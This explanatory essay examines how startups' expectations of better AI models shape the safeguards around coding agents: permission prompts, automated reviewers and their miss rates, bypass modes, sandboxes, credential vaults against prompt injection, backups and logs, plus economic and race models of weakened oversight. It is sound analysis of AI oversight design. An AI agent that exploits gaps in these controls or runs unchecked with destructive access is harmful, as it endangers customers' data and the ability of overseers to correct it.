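# How startups' bets on rapidly improving AI models shape the safeguards they build

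## What is a bet on better models, and what is a safety architecture?

Most startups that sell AI products pay to use models from laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead of training their own. These laboratories release stronger versions every few months. Because a product takes time to build, its designers have to choose whether to design for the model available today or the one they expect to be available once they have customers. Designing for the expected model is a bet on better models, and people at both laboratories have publicly recommended it.

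The same designers decide how much freedom to give the AI. Some products now run commands on a customer's computers, edit files and send requests to other services. A product's safety architecture is the set of parts that determine what the AI may do, who checks it, what it can access and what people can undo afterwards. A firm that expects a better model soon might make these parts weaker because the new model will make fewer mistakes, or stronger because it will be able to do more. Most of the evidence on which happens is about AI that writes software, because the companies that make it publish the most about permissions.

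### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and an engineer asks an AI model to find and fix the fault. A model that uses software tools to complete a task like this is called an agent. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, sends it the engineer's request and a list of available tools, reads the reply, and carries out any action the reply contains. Each action is a tool call. The first tool call opens the billing code, and the harness passes the contents back to the model. The next runs the shop's automated tests, and one fails. The model then finds duplicate rows in the customer database and writes a command to delete them.

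What the harness can do with that command depends on the command's form. Many agents work through bash, a standard program for typing commands to a computer. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that a bash tool gives the harness only a string of characters, "the same shape for every action", whether the agent is reading a file or deleting a table. If the designers build a dedicated tool for database changes, the harness instead receives labelled fields, such as the table and the rows, and can block the action, show it to a person or log it.

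Some parts of a harness, which engineers call scaffolding, exist only to make up for a model's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, tended to end long tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once, so Anthropic's engineers added a routine that cleared the history and started afresh. The next model they tried, Opus 4.5, did not have this problem, so the routine was no longer needed.

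Other parts are harder to classify. In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications in which one agent planned the work, another wrote the code in stages, and a third clicked through the result and graded it. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the stages but kept the grading agent. It had become unnecessary overhead on easier work, but it still caught faults in the parts of an application that were at the edge of what the model could do.

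Scaffolding is easy to confuse with safeguards because the word "harness" can cover both. *Agent Harness Design* defines a harness as "the software scaffolding around a model" and includes guardrails in it. The paper advises developers to prune "the structure or boundaries" in their applications as models improve, and also recommends that a person confirm actions that are hard to reverse. A startup that follows both recommendations has to work out for itself which boundaries compensate for a weakness in the model and which limit the damage from failures.

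### The bet as its advocates put it

In April 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was interviewed for the 20VC podcast episode *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*. The host, an investor, said that he avoided companies building on other firms' models because OpenAI's releases kept wiping them out. Altman replied that startups could either assume that the model would not improve and build "all these little things on top of it", or assume that models would keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95 percent of the world should bet on continued improvement, but said that many startups had bet against it. If a company's product only fixes GPT-4's shortcomings, a much better GPT-5 removes the reason to buy it, and Altman said of such companies that "we're going to steamroll you". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested that investors ask whether a hundredfold improvement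 in the model would excite the company.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described this bet in a February 2026 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*: "We build for the model six months from now." Cherny advised founders to do the same. A product designed this way may work badly at first, but Cherny thinks that otherwise a rival who builds for the next model will overtake it.

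Cherny then applied the idea to scaffolding, the engineering work around a model, according to an automatic transcript of the interview by Versolexis. He said scaffolding can raise performance by perhaps 10 to 20 percent, depending on the field, but the next model wipes out the gain. A team can build the scaffolding and rebuild it later, or wait and get the improvement from the next model without that work. He called scaffolding "technical debt", a programmers' term for work that has to be redone later, and said that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier.

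The 10 to 20 percent was a rough figure given in conversation, but some of Anthropic's test results fit it. On BrowseComp, a test of how well agents search the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 68% and Opus 4.6 84%, all using the same method to summarise their earlier work. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its score on a related test from 60.4% to 67.2%, a relative gain of about 11%, which is small compared with the jump between models. Another change to the harness had a much larger effect. Letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its own tools raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%, a relative gain of about 36% with no change of model. The software engineer Osmani goes further in *Agent Harness Engineering*, arguing that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one.

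All these figures measure how well an agent completes its task. They help a startup decide whether to build a notes folder, but are almost no help in deciding whether to keep a lock on the customer database.

Altman and Cherny also work for companies that sell models, and a startup that builds less itself depends more on those companies. But customers repeat the advice too. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, an interview series that Cherny hosts, the chief technology officer of the finance-software company Ramp said that the firm tries to build for the models it expects in three to six months, because a product built for today's model may ship too late. Ramp's engineers keep removing scaffolding that better models have made unnecessary.

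### The parts of a safety architecture

When the online shop's agent produces its command to delete the duplicate rows, the simplest safeguard is a permission prompt, where the harness stops and asks the engineer to approve the command. Claude Code began this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* describes it as read-only by default, needing permission before it changes a file or runs a command. A few harmless commands that only display text were exempt. A list of such exemptions is called an allowlist. With an allowlist, the agent might open the billing code without asking but would still need approval to delete the rows.

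An approval prompt protects the database only if the engineer reads it. People who see many prompts tend to start approving them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of requests (many of which were presumably harmless), and it treats approval fatigue as a reason to distrust constant prompting.

An automated reviewer puts a second AI model in the engineer's place. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, explains it in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The reviewing model checks the proposed tool call against the conversation that led to it, so if the user has written "don't push", it should block an attempt to push code to a shared repository. At the shop, such a reviewer ought to catch an attempt to delete customer records, since the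 engineer asked only for a bug fix, but it will sometimes miss it. The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through is its miss rate, and Anthropic acknowledges that no defence of this kind reduces it to zero.

Users can also switch off both the prompts and the reviewer. In this bypass mode, the deletion runs without approval. Anthropic named its switch for this mode "dangerously-skip-permissions", and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the setting unsafe in most situations.

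Other safeguards do not depend on anyone judging the command correctly. A sandbox restricts the files and networks that an agent's commands can reach. Claude Code's sandbox, as InfoQ (2026) describes it, lets the agent write inside the project folder and denies network access by default. If the shop's database runs on another machine, the deletion command cannot reach it, whoever approved it. But someone has to reconfigure the sandbox each time the agent needs to do something new, and a bug fix that needs the database will not work until someone allows access to it.

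Credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, set a narrower limit. An agent with a read-only key can find the duplicate rows but cannot delete them. Some designs keep the key away from the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs agents for other companies. The service stores the keys to outside services in a vault outside the sandbox, and a separate program attaches the right key to each outgoing request. The agent never has these keys, so an attacker who hides instructions in a file it reads (prompt injection) cannot trick it into revealing them.

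If an agent deletes customer records, backups can restore them only if the agent could not delete the backups too. A backup that opens with the same key as the database may be lost along with it. Logs let people reconstruct what happened. Anthropic's hosted service keeps an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and stores it outside the harness so that it survives a crash. Giving the agent its own account also helps, because otherwise the log attributes the agent's deletions to the engineer whose account it used.

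Anthropic's main distinction is between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. Prompts and automated reviewers are forms of supervision. Sandboxes, narrow credentials and separate backups are forms of containment, which limits the damage whatever the agent decides.

### What counts as looser or sturdier

Four questions make it possible to compare one design with another, or one product with its own earlier version.

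| Question | A looser answer | A sturdier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks an action? | Nobody checks the deletion before it runs | A person who reads the request, or a reviewer with a low miss rate, has to allow it |
| What can the agent reach? | The live database, with a key that permits deletion | A copy of the database, or the live one with a read-only key |
| What can people undo? | Very little, since the backups open with the same key | The whole deletion, from backups the agent cannot touch |
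| What does the system record? | Actions under the engineer's name, in a file the agent can edit | Every tool call, under the agent's own identity, in an append-only log |

Replacing a person with an automated reviewer counts as loosening a safeguard only if the automated reviewer lets more dangerous actions through than the person would.

Products often give agents more freedom in one respect and less in another. InfoQ reported that permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, so people checked fewer actions while the sandbox limited what the agent could reach. Ramp pairs its bet on future models with read-only keys and a rule that agents get only the access they need. Its technology chief told Anthropic that these layers allow the company to give agents more freedom. Cherny, who regards scaffolding as debt, told Y Combinator that Cowork, Anthropic's agent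 for people who do not program, has protections against deletions and runs all its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one.

Developers can even cite their expectation that models will improve as a reason for tighter limits. The engineers who built Anthropic's hosted service considered giving the agent keys with limited permissions. They decided that this relied on a guess about what Claude couldn't do with such a key, while Claude was "getting increasingly smart", so they moved the keys to where Claude couldn't access them.

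Loosening can be just as easy to miss, since it may look like tidying up. Claude Code has a tool for editing files, which lets the harness reliably detect that a file is about to change and show the user the edit for approval. Cat Wu, who works on the product, told Willison that the team could probably remove the tool for people who use auto mode and be fine. Removing it would simplify the harness but also take away a point where a person can step in. In another case, Cherny's team replaced the list of files the agent had read with a one-line summary. Cherny said they could not have shipped this change six months earlier, when the model still often read the wrong thing. Some users objected, and the team added a setting that brings the details back.

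No known dataset matches firms' forecasts of model progress with the safeguards they ship. Evidence of a link has to come from company statements, design changes with known dates, and incidents. Many of the statements come from people with a product to sell. A safeguard may change soon after a new model arrives for other reasons, such as customer complaints about delays or the discovery of a security hole. Incidents are also made public unevenly.

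Anthropic and OpenAI, the best-documented firms, are unusual because they make agents themselves as well as supplying models to startups, so they can plan around models that nobody outside has seen. Wu said that the Claude Code team meets often with colleagues across Anthropic to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do, and that the company has hired outside testers to attack auto mode. A startup with ten employees has to guess what the next model will be able to do, and it probably has no one to attack its reviewer before customers rely on it.

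## Why might the bet loosen oversight, and why might it strengthen it?

Suppose the online shop gets its bug-fixing agent from a ten-person startup that expects a model within six months that makes half as many harmful mistakes. Every check on the agent takes somebody's time, and that time is well spent only when the check stops a mistake. If an unchecked action does 50 cents of harm on average and an engineer's approval takes 40 cents' worth of working time, asking for approval is worthwhile. Once a better model cuts the average harm to 25 cents, approval costs more than it saves, even if the engineer catches every mistake.

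*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this trade-off into a formula:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of one review, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. β measures how far errors spread, since an unreviewed action may build on an earlier unreviewed mistake. The expected cost per action, T, is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh) when that value lies between 0 and 1. If β is 1.5 and h is about a third of c, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed minimizes T.

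The accompanying text concludes that some autonomy is worthwhile in such cases but full autonomy is not, because errors spread and the last unreviewed actions add the most expected harm. But by the same formula, reviewing nothing becomes cheapest once h falls below c/(1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the cost of a review in this example. If a review costs $1 and a better model cuts the expected harm from 30 cents to 15, the recommendation changes from reviewing about a fifth of the actions to reviewing none. The formula is a conceptual sketch with no data behind it, but it shows how a modest improvement in the model could remove the case for checking each action.

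Engineering time is scarce too. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who has less time for a fragile module because they keep re-checking a reliable one. By this reasoning, when the model improves, engineers should shift their review to the places where the agent still fails, without necessarily reviewing less overall. But a startup with a long list of unbuilt features may spend the freed hours on those instead.

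The bet's deadline makes looser oversight more likely. The "subsumption window" is the time between a product's launch and the arrival of a model that can do the product's main job unaided. If a startup expects the window to last a year, delaying launch by a month to build safeguards removes about a twelfth of its selling time, while a rival that skips the work gets that month of sales.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

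A startup may also have too little money to pay for the worst damage its agent can cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when someone who causes an accident has assets worth less than the damage. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000.

In Shavell's model, a party chooses a level of care that costs x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises. If an accident costs L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a party with no aversion to risk and assets y, smaller than L, will minimise x + p(x)y. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm has to pay for it, parties with very few assets take no care, and beyond that threshold care rises with assets.

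Suppose a startup has $2 million, and its agent can reach data whose loss would cost customers $50 million. Separate backups would cut the yearly chance of losing the data from 2% to 1%. That would reduce expected losses by $500,000 a year, but only $20,000 of the reduction would go to the startup, because it can lose no more than its $2 million. If the backups cost $100,000 a year, the startup has no financial reason to buy them.

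The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If the startup had $6 million instead, the backups would lower its expected payment under strict liability by $60,000, still less than they cost. But under negligence, if the courts count the backups as proper care, buying them would remove the whole expected payment of $120,000, so the startup would buy them.

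AI makes it easy for a small firm to cause large losses. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to companies that sell automated legal help. Many are young and have little money, yet they can serve thousands of people cheaply, and one systematic error could harm all of those people. Many also limit their liability by contract. At a much larger scale, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judged that a sudden liability of about $20 billion could plausibly bankrupt several of the startups that build frontier models, though it concluded that the greatest potential for insurance to influence firms lies elsewhere.

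A lack of assets could make a young firm careless with any AI model. The bet on better models makes this worse by increasing the loss an accident could cause. In Shavell's model of strict liability, once that loss exceeds a risk-neutral firm's assets, the care the firm chooses no longer depends on the size of the loss. So if a startup lets a better AI model into its customers' live databases, the customers need more protection, but liability gives the startup no more reason to provide it. Shavell's model leaves out a strong motive for care, since a startup that wipes out one customer's records may also lose its other customers and the business its founders hoped to build.

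### More work for a better model

A better model may do the same work with fewer mistakes, but firms adopt better models largely to give them more to do. Total harm can then rise even as the harm per action falls.

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and each harmful action costs $5,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × $5,000, or $500 a day. A better model halves the rate of harmful actions to one in 20,000, which would cut the expected loss to $250 a day if the number of actions stayed the same. But if the firm has the new model carry out four times as many actions, the expected loss rises to 4,000 × 1/20,000 × $5,000, or $1,000 a day.

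In general, the expected loss is N × p × L, where N is the number of actions, p the probability that an action is harmful and L the average cost of a harmful one. Suppose a new model multiplies N by A, p by E and L by S. The expected loss falls only if A × E × S is less than 1. In the example, the product is 4 × ½ × 1 = 2, so the expected loss doubles. With four times as many actions, it falls only if fewer than one action in 40,000 is harmful. If the agent also gets access to more valuable systems and the average harm doubles, the rate must be below one in 80,000.

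A larger total loss may still be worthwhile for a firm that earns money on each of the extra 3,000 actions. But the new model changes which safeguards are worth paying for. The loss per action fell from 50 cents to 25, so a 40-cent approval now costs more than the loss it could prevent. A sandbox is different because the firm builds and maintains one for all the actions. Suppose it costs $600 a day and prevents 90% of the loss. It would prevent $450 of losses a day with the old model, which is less than it costs, but $900 with the new one. The new model therefore gives this firm a reason to drop the approval prompts and build the sandbox.

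Agents have been working for longer stretches. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so this describes only the most ambitious users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic also noted smooth growth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Anthropic suggested that users had also come to trust the agent and set it harder tasks, and that the product had kept improving. In the formula, this means people can raise N because they have grown used to the agent, even if no one has measured a fall in p.

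The assumption that p stays constant is also less reliable in longer runs. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) cites experiments in which a model reused its own early false claim as a premise for later ones, and others in which planting wrong steps in a model's working text lowered its accuracy on later steps. The second effect appeared in models of different sizes, but not in the versions tested with extended reasoning on. Where one error makes later errors more likely, 4,000 actions in one long run are riskier than 4,000 separate ones, and limiting what a bad run can affect is worth more than the simple formula implies.

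There is also a more optimistic argument that the bet could strengthen oversight. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a rushed but reasonable developer who cares about both safety and usefulness. If each further gain in usefulness matters less than the last, the developer will give up more usefulness for safety as models become more capable. A startup whose product is already good enough can tolerate a reviewer that slows it down. This works only if the standard for "good enough" stays fixed, and a strong competitor may keep raising it.

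### Does the case against scaffolding apply to containment?

Cherny objected that the next model soon wipes out the gain from scaffolding. Waiting for a better model works much less well for containment, which matters when the agent fails.

Anthropic's routine for clearing a model's history shows why the argument works for scaffolding. A team that had never built the routine would have had some unfinished tasks for a few months, until the new model could finish them. A team that delays separating its backups from its database also gets a better model later, and probably fewer deletions. But each deletion still does as much damage, and the new model cannot restore records that the old one erased. In the illustrative case, containment that cuts the average harm from $5,000 to $500 removes 90% of the expected loss with either model.

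Waiting for a better model is also most dangerous at the start. A startup that designs for the model it expects in six months has to run today's weaker model until then. If it sets permissions to suit the future model, the weaker one operates under them in the meantime. Building only the scaffolding that the future model will need is less dangerous, because it just makes the product clumsy for a while.

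The Claude Code team keeps a framed copy of Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" on its wall, according to the summary of the Y Combinator interview in *All insights*. Sutton argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on human expertise. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that people easily mistake better performance for better safety, because fewer errors usually do mean fewer chances of harm. It argues that safety depends on the setting in which people use the system. A model with access to the live database may be more dangerous than a predecessor that made twice as many errors but worked on a copy.

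Part of Cherny's argument does carry over. According to the same notes, his team adds and removes tools every couple of weeks. When a harness changes that often, developers have to preserve its safeguards through each rewrite and remember why they were there. A read-only key that the database enforces does not depend on the harness. A startup that expects to throw away its code every six months therefore has a practical reason to put containment outside that code.

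Some features are part scaffolding and part safeguard. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent proposes a plan before it changes any code. Traces' *Summary* of the interview quotes Cherny as saying that the mode only adds one sentence to the prompt, "please don't code". Alastair (2026), in *Today's Pod Shot*, noted that Cherny also thought the mode probably had about a month left. If models learn to plan without the instruction, it will no longer be needed as scaffolding. But some users may have relied on the pause to read the plan and stop a bad idea, and they would lose that checkpoint if the mode were removed. By this description the checkpoint was weak, because it worked only as long as the model obeyed the instruction.

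### Risk compensation and races

People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes two versions of this idea. Peltzman linked compulsory seatbelts to more aggressive driving, which cancelled part of their benefit. Wilde proposed that populations keep to a target level of risk, which would cancel all of it. If the shop's model makes errors half as often, total errors stay the same when the startup doubles the number of actions and double when it quadruples them, as in the example.

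Better safeguards, like better models, can lead people to loosen oversight. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code came with far fewer permission prompts, so users traded some of the added protection for convenience. Whether they ended up safer depends on how much damage the sandbox prevents and how many dangerous actions users would have stopped if prompted.

Competition can increase the offset. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors built a model in which firms choose between safer and more capable AI systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes what happens in the model when researchers find a way to make every system safer. A firm can keep its performance the same and lower its risk, or it can use the discovery to field a riskier, more capable system and beat its rivals. The second choice can cancel the whole safety gain. Total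 risk can even rise, though only under restrictive assumptions.

A safer model still makes firms safer if they are already at the limit of performance, because they cannot gain more performance by taking more risk. Oddly, this implies that small safety improvements help most where firms care least about safety. A startup whose agent already runs in bypass mode with full access has few safeguards left to loosen, so a model that makes fewer errors makes it safer. A careful startup could give up its permission prompts and access limits in response, so only a large enough improvement is sure to make it safer.

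*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, which puts pressure on every team to lower s. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

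Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by d/n, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), but if μ is at least en, teams choose full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

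The risk of disaster is higher when teams know something about capabilities than in this case, where they know nothing. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of zero when no team knows any capability, not even its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both.

This last result depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two states racing for a military technology, a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the leader wins. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and over 99% at 10. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness was high.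 States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but close rivals cut safety drastically to win.

Startups differ from these teams in that many can win customers at once, and a deleted database hurts one customer, not the whole world. But startups that rent the same model from the same laboratory probably start out close together, which is where Emery-Xu and colleagues found the sharpest cuts in safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race that is closer to a product market. In every round, two developers choose whether to follow safety precautions, and they share the revenue from their current products in proportion to their speed. If skipping the precautions makes one developer twice as fast, it takes two thirds of that round's revenue, long before anyone wins the race.

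*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the most recent race model, separates two motives for racing that earlier work tends to treat as one. Laboratories compete for the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative scenario, three laboratories complete the last stage of AI development in 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other motive is removed first, and for 65% when averaged over both orders.

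In Gan's model, laboratories choose how fast to do research while their safety effort stays fixed, so it cannot predict which safeguards a startup will cut. But it does imply that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone. A startup that keeps a slow approval step on principle may be in the same position.

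### When checking costs more than doing

In the race models, firms cut safety to get ahead of rivals. A firm with no rivals could still stop checking if checking became too expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power lowers the cost of doing the task. The cost of verifying it equals w × t/S, where w is the wage, t is the time until an error shows up, and S is the checkers' experience. A wrong answer in a chat shows up in seconds, but a hidden flaw in a billing system may take months to appear.

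Firms automate a task when automation costs less than the wage, and people verify it when verification costs less than a fixed budget. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Suppose people can afford to check 40% of all tasks, and agents can cheaply do those and another 10%. If a better model raises the agents' share from 50% to 80%, and neither the rules nor the tasks people can afford to check change, the unverified part grows from 10% of all tasks to 40%.

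Catalini and colleagues write the resulting harm as (1 − τ)(1 − s) × A, where τ is how closely agents follow what people want, s is the share of deployed work that people can verify, and A is the volume of that work. This resembles the expected-loss formula with an added term for checking. Even if agents behave better, harm can still rise if they do more work and people can check less of it. A firm may rationally accept this if verification would cost more than the share of a failure's cost it expects to bear, as in Shavell's problem of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

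Using a second AI to check an agent's work lowers the cost, but in this model, a reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots approves the mistakes that most need catching. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared blind spots but do not measure it, so their model cannot show how well automated reviewers work. They also expect people to get worse at checking as agents take over the routine work that people learn from.

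Some of that decline may come from habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Approvals based on those assumptions take less effort than careful ones, but they are also less useful as a safeguard.

Containment is a minor part of this theory, one of several design choices that limit how far agents drift from what people want. For a startup, it offers a way around the budget problem. If the shop can restore its records from a backup that the agent cannot touch, a bad deletion takes an hour to fix, and the shop can leave more of the agent's actions unverified. Restoring a backup won't fix an error that stays hidden for months, such as a discount wrongly applied to thousands of invoices, because by then the backups contain the error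 too.

### What each account predicts in products

| Account | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Better models make fewer errors | Prompts for routine actions disappear soon after a new model arrives, and sandboxes and keys stay as they were |
| Firms cannot pay for large harms | Young firms protect customers' data less well than rich firms with similar agents, and improve as their assets grow |
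| Firms race their rivals | Safeguards that delay a launch or annoy users go first, soon after a close rival moves and whether or not the model has changed |
| Safety gains invite more risk | A new safeguard or a safer model comes with wider access, longer runs or fewer checks |
| Human checking is too expensive | People look at a shrinking share of actions, and automated reviewers take over |
| More work makes containment pay | Sandboxes, narrower keys and separate backups arrive before extra autonomy or together with it |

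Fewer permission prompts would fit nearly every row, so the agent's access is better evidence of which explanation is right. If a startup drops its prompts and moves the agent to a copy of the database in the same release, containment explains the change well. If it drops them but leaves the agent with a key that can delete both the live records and the backups, one of the other rows must explain the change. Dates help to choose among those rows. A change in the week after a competitor's launch points to a race, while one that follows a new model, when no competitor has just launched, points to an expected fall in errors.

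## What do firms tell investors about autonomy and safeguards?

Founders who expect AI models to improve greatly have good reason to tell investors so, because the future product is a large part of what they are selling. They have less reason to explain how they will control that product. The AI laboratories, by contrast, have written safety commitments that tighten as models improve. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met one of its own safety thresholds, based on models it expected to have later.

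### What the pitches promise

Foundation Capital's *Software, meet your new user* recounts a conversation at the venture capital firm's annual investor meeting with founders of two companies it backs, Turing and Arize. Turing's chief executive wants most knowledge work to be "agents first, humans second", with an agent starting each task and a person checking and redirecting it. The chief executive also imagines that in three years agents will run for months at a time. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and its product chief wants agents to become the software's main users. The agents would find their own failures, write tests for them and ship the next version.

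Agents that run for months would roughly continue a recent trend. Foundation Capital cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the longest task an agent could complete alone had grown from 2 hours to 12 in a year. If that sixfold annual growth continued for three more years, the figure would reach 12 × 6³ = 2,592 hours, or 108 days of continuous work. But METR's estimates of this kind measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and give the length at which agents succeed about half the time. A customer would want a much higher success rate before leaving an agent alone with its database for that long.

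Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a larger venture firm, published its partners' ideas about what startups would build in 2026. Four of the ideas concern agents that take over office work, and the table lists them beside the two founders' pitches.

| Pitch | Autonomy promised | Model progress assumed | Safeguard named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (Foundation Capital) | Agents start most knowledge work and eventually run for months | Agents can handle ever longer tasks | People verify and redirect the work |
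| Arize (Foundation Capital) | Agents find and fix their own failures | New models arrive so often that a firm should be able to swap one in within a day | Monitoring and tests, some of which agents write |
| Voice agents (a16z) | Agents handle entire workflows and customer relationships | Models "continue to improve" | None |
| Teams of agents in large firms (a16z) | Agents run whole processes without constant direction | None stated | Agent supervisors, and governance staff who audit the agents |
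| Applications without prompts (a16z) | Software acts before the user asks | None stated | The user reviews the proposed action |
| Bank and insurance systems (a16z) | Agents complete routine steps in processing a mortgage | None stated | None |

When these pitches name a safeguard, it is nearly always a person checking the work. Foundation Capital expects one person to direct hundreds of agents, and it lists as an open question how managers will review all that work. If 100 agents each produce ten results a day and a careful check takes five minutes, checking everything would take about 83 hours a day. One person working eight hours a day could check about a tenth of it.

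None of the six pitches mentions a sandbox, a read-only key or a separate backup. Foundation Capital lists what agents can access, what they may do and who is accountable for them among the technology's "unsolved pieces". Yet Arize had already connected its agents to Slack, Salesforce and other internal systems. It is unclear from the account whether those agents can change records or only read them.

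Foundation Capital's advice to build a harness that works with any model could strengthen oversight, although it gives this advice for commercial reasons. A firm that follows it has to keep its access rules outside the model, so they stay in place when it switches models. An automated reviewer may be less reliable after a switch, because the firm may have tuned it to the old model's mistakes, and a one-day switch leaves little time to test it on the new model's.

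The other recommendation is to build a "context graph", a record of each business decision, the reasons for it, and how it turned out. Foundation Capital values this record because agents can learn from it. It could also show an investigator why an agent deleted a customer's account, as long as the agent could not edit the record.

Monitoring can help a startup sell its product, which gives a founder a reason to mention it to investors, whereas a separate backup earns nothing until something goes wrong.

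### Why pitches are weak evidence of design

Venture firms choose which founders to put on stage, and those founders are speaking to investors looking for fast-growing companies. A pitch also describes the product the founders hope to have in a few years, while permission settings apply to the version customers use today. Turing's chief executive could make the same forecast whether the company's current agents ran in bypass mode or needed approval for every change.

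An outsider can learn very little about a startup's safeguards from a pitch that leaves them out. As an invented example, suppose half of all agent startups have strong containment, and that 90% of those leave it out of their pitch, as do 95% of the startups without it (the other 5% exaggerate). A pitch that omits containment then raises the probability that the startup lacks it only from 50% to about 51%, while a pitch that mentions containment raises the probability that the startup has it from 50% to 67%. Whatever the exact percentages, a mention is more informative than an omission wherever most firms leave the subject out.

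Pitches are better evidence of what firms and their investors expect than of the safeguards firms build. Olivia Moore, the a16z partner who wrote about voice agents, expects businesses to connect the agents more deeply to their systems and give them more freedom. She cites improving models as a reason every company should have voice agents. Her bet on better models points towards looser oversight. But it reflects what an investor wants from a whole category of products, and the companies that build them may add limits she had no reason to discuss.

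Investors do sometimes want startups to earn trust. Another a16z partner, Zabie Elmgren, predicted that the winners in software for monitoring cities and power grids would be firms that earn public confidence and protect privacy. In that market, the public can object to a product before anyone installs it, whereas a business that buys a voice agent may not find out how much access the agent has until something goes wrong.

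### Earlier evidence from a survey of startups

For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021. Of the 3,790 firms they contacted, 225 (about 6%) responded. On average, these firms were about four years old and had 36 employees.

In the detailed results, 93 of the 160 firms (58%) had ethical AI principles. Because of these principles, 37 firms had turned down business, 33 had dropped training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the firms with principles reported taking at least one such step. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a law firm's summary of a larger version of the survey, gives the same 58% and adds that 40% had never given anything up to follow their policy.

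Bessen and colleagues report conflicting results on investors. Their abstract says that startups with institutional funding beyond the seed stage were more likely to have principles, but in their main regressions these startups were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them. They also ran a model that included an interaction between this type of funding and having raised money before 2020. The interaction was positive, at 37 points, but the separate effects were −47 and −6 points, so a firm with both kinds of funding was still about 16 points less likely to have principles than a firm with neither.

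Business partners and regulation were more clearly associated with having principles. Startups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those that had dealt with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. Startups that shared data with a large technology company were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business over their principles and 15 points more likely to have dropped data. Bessen and colleagues made no causal claim. Large companies may pass on their norms, or they may prefer to work with startups that already have some.

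*AI Startups and Ethics*, a slide deck (Impink, 2024), says startups find it difficult to drop data or refuse customers because doing so is expensive and they have no slack resources to pay for it. The same would apply to a separate backup system.

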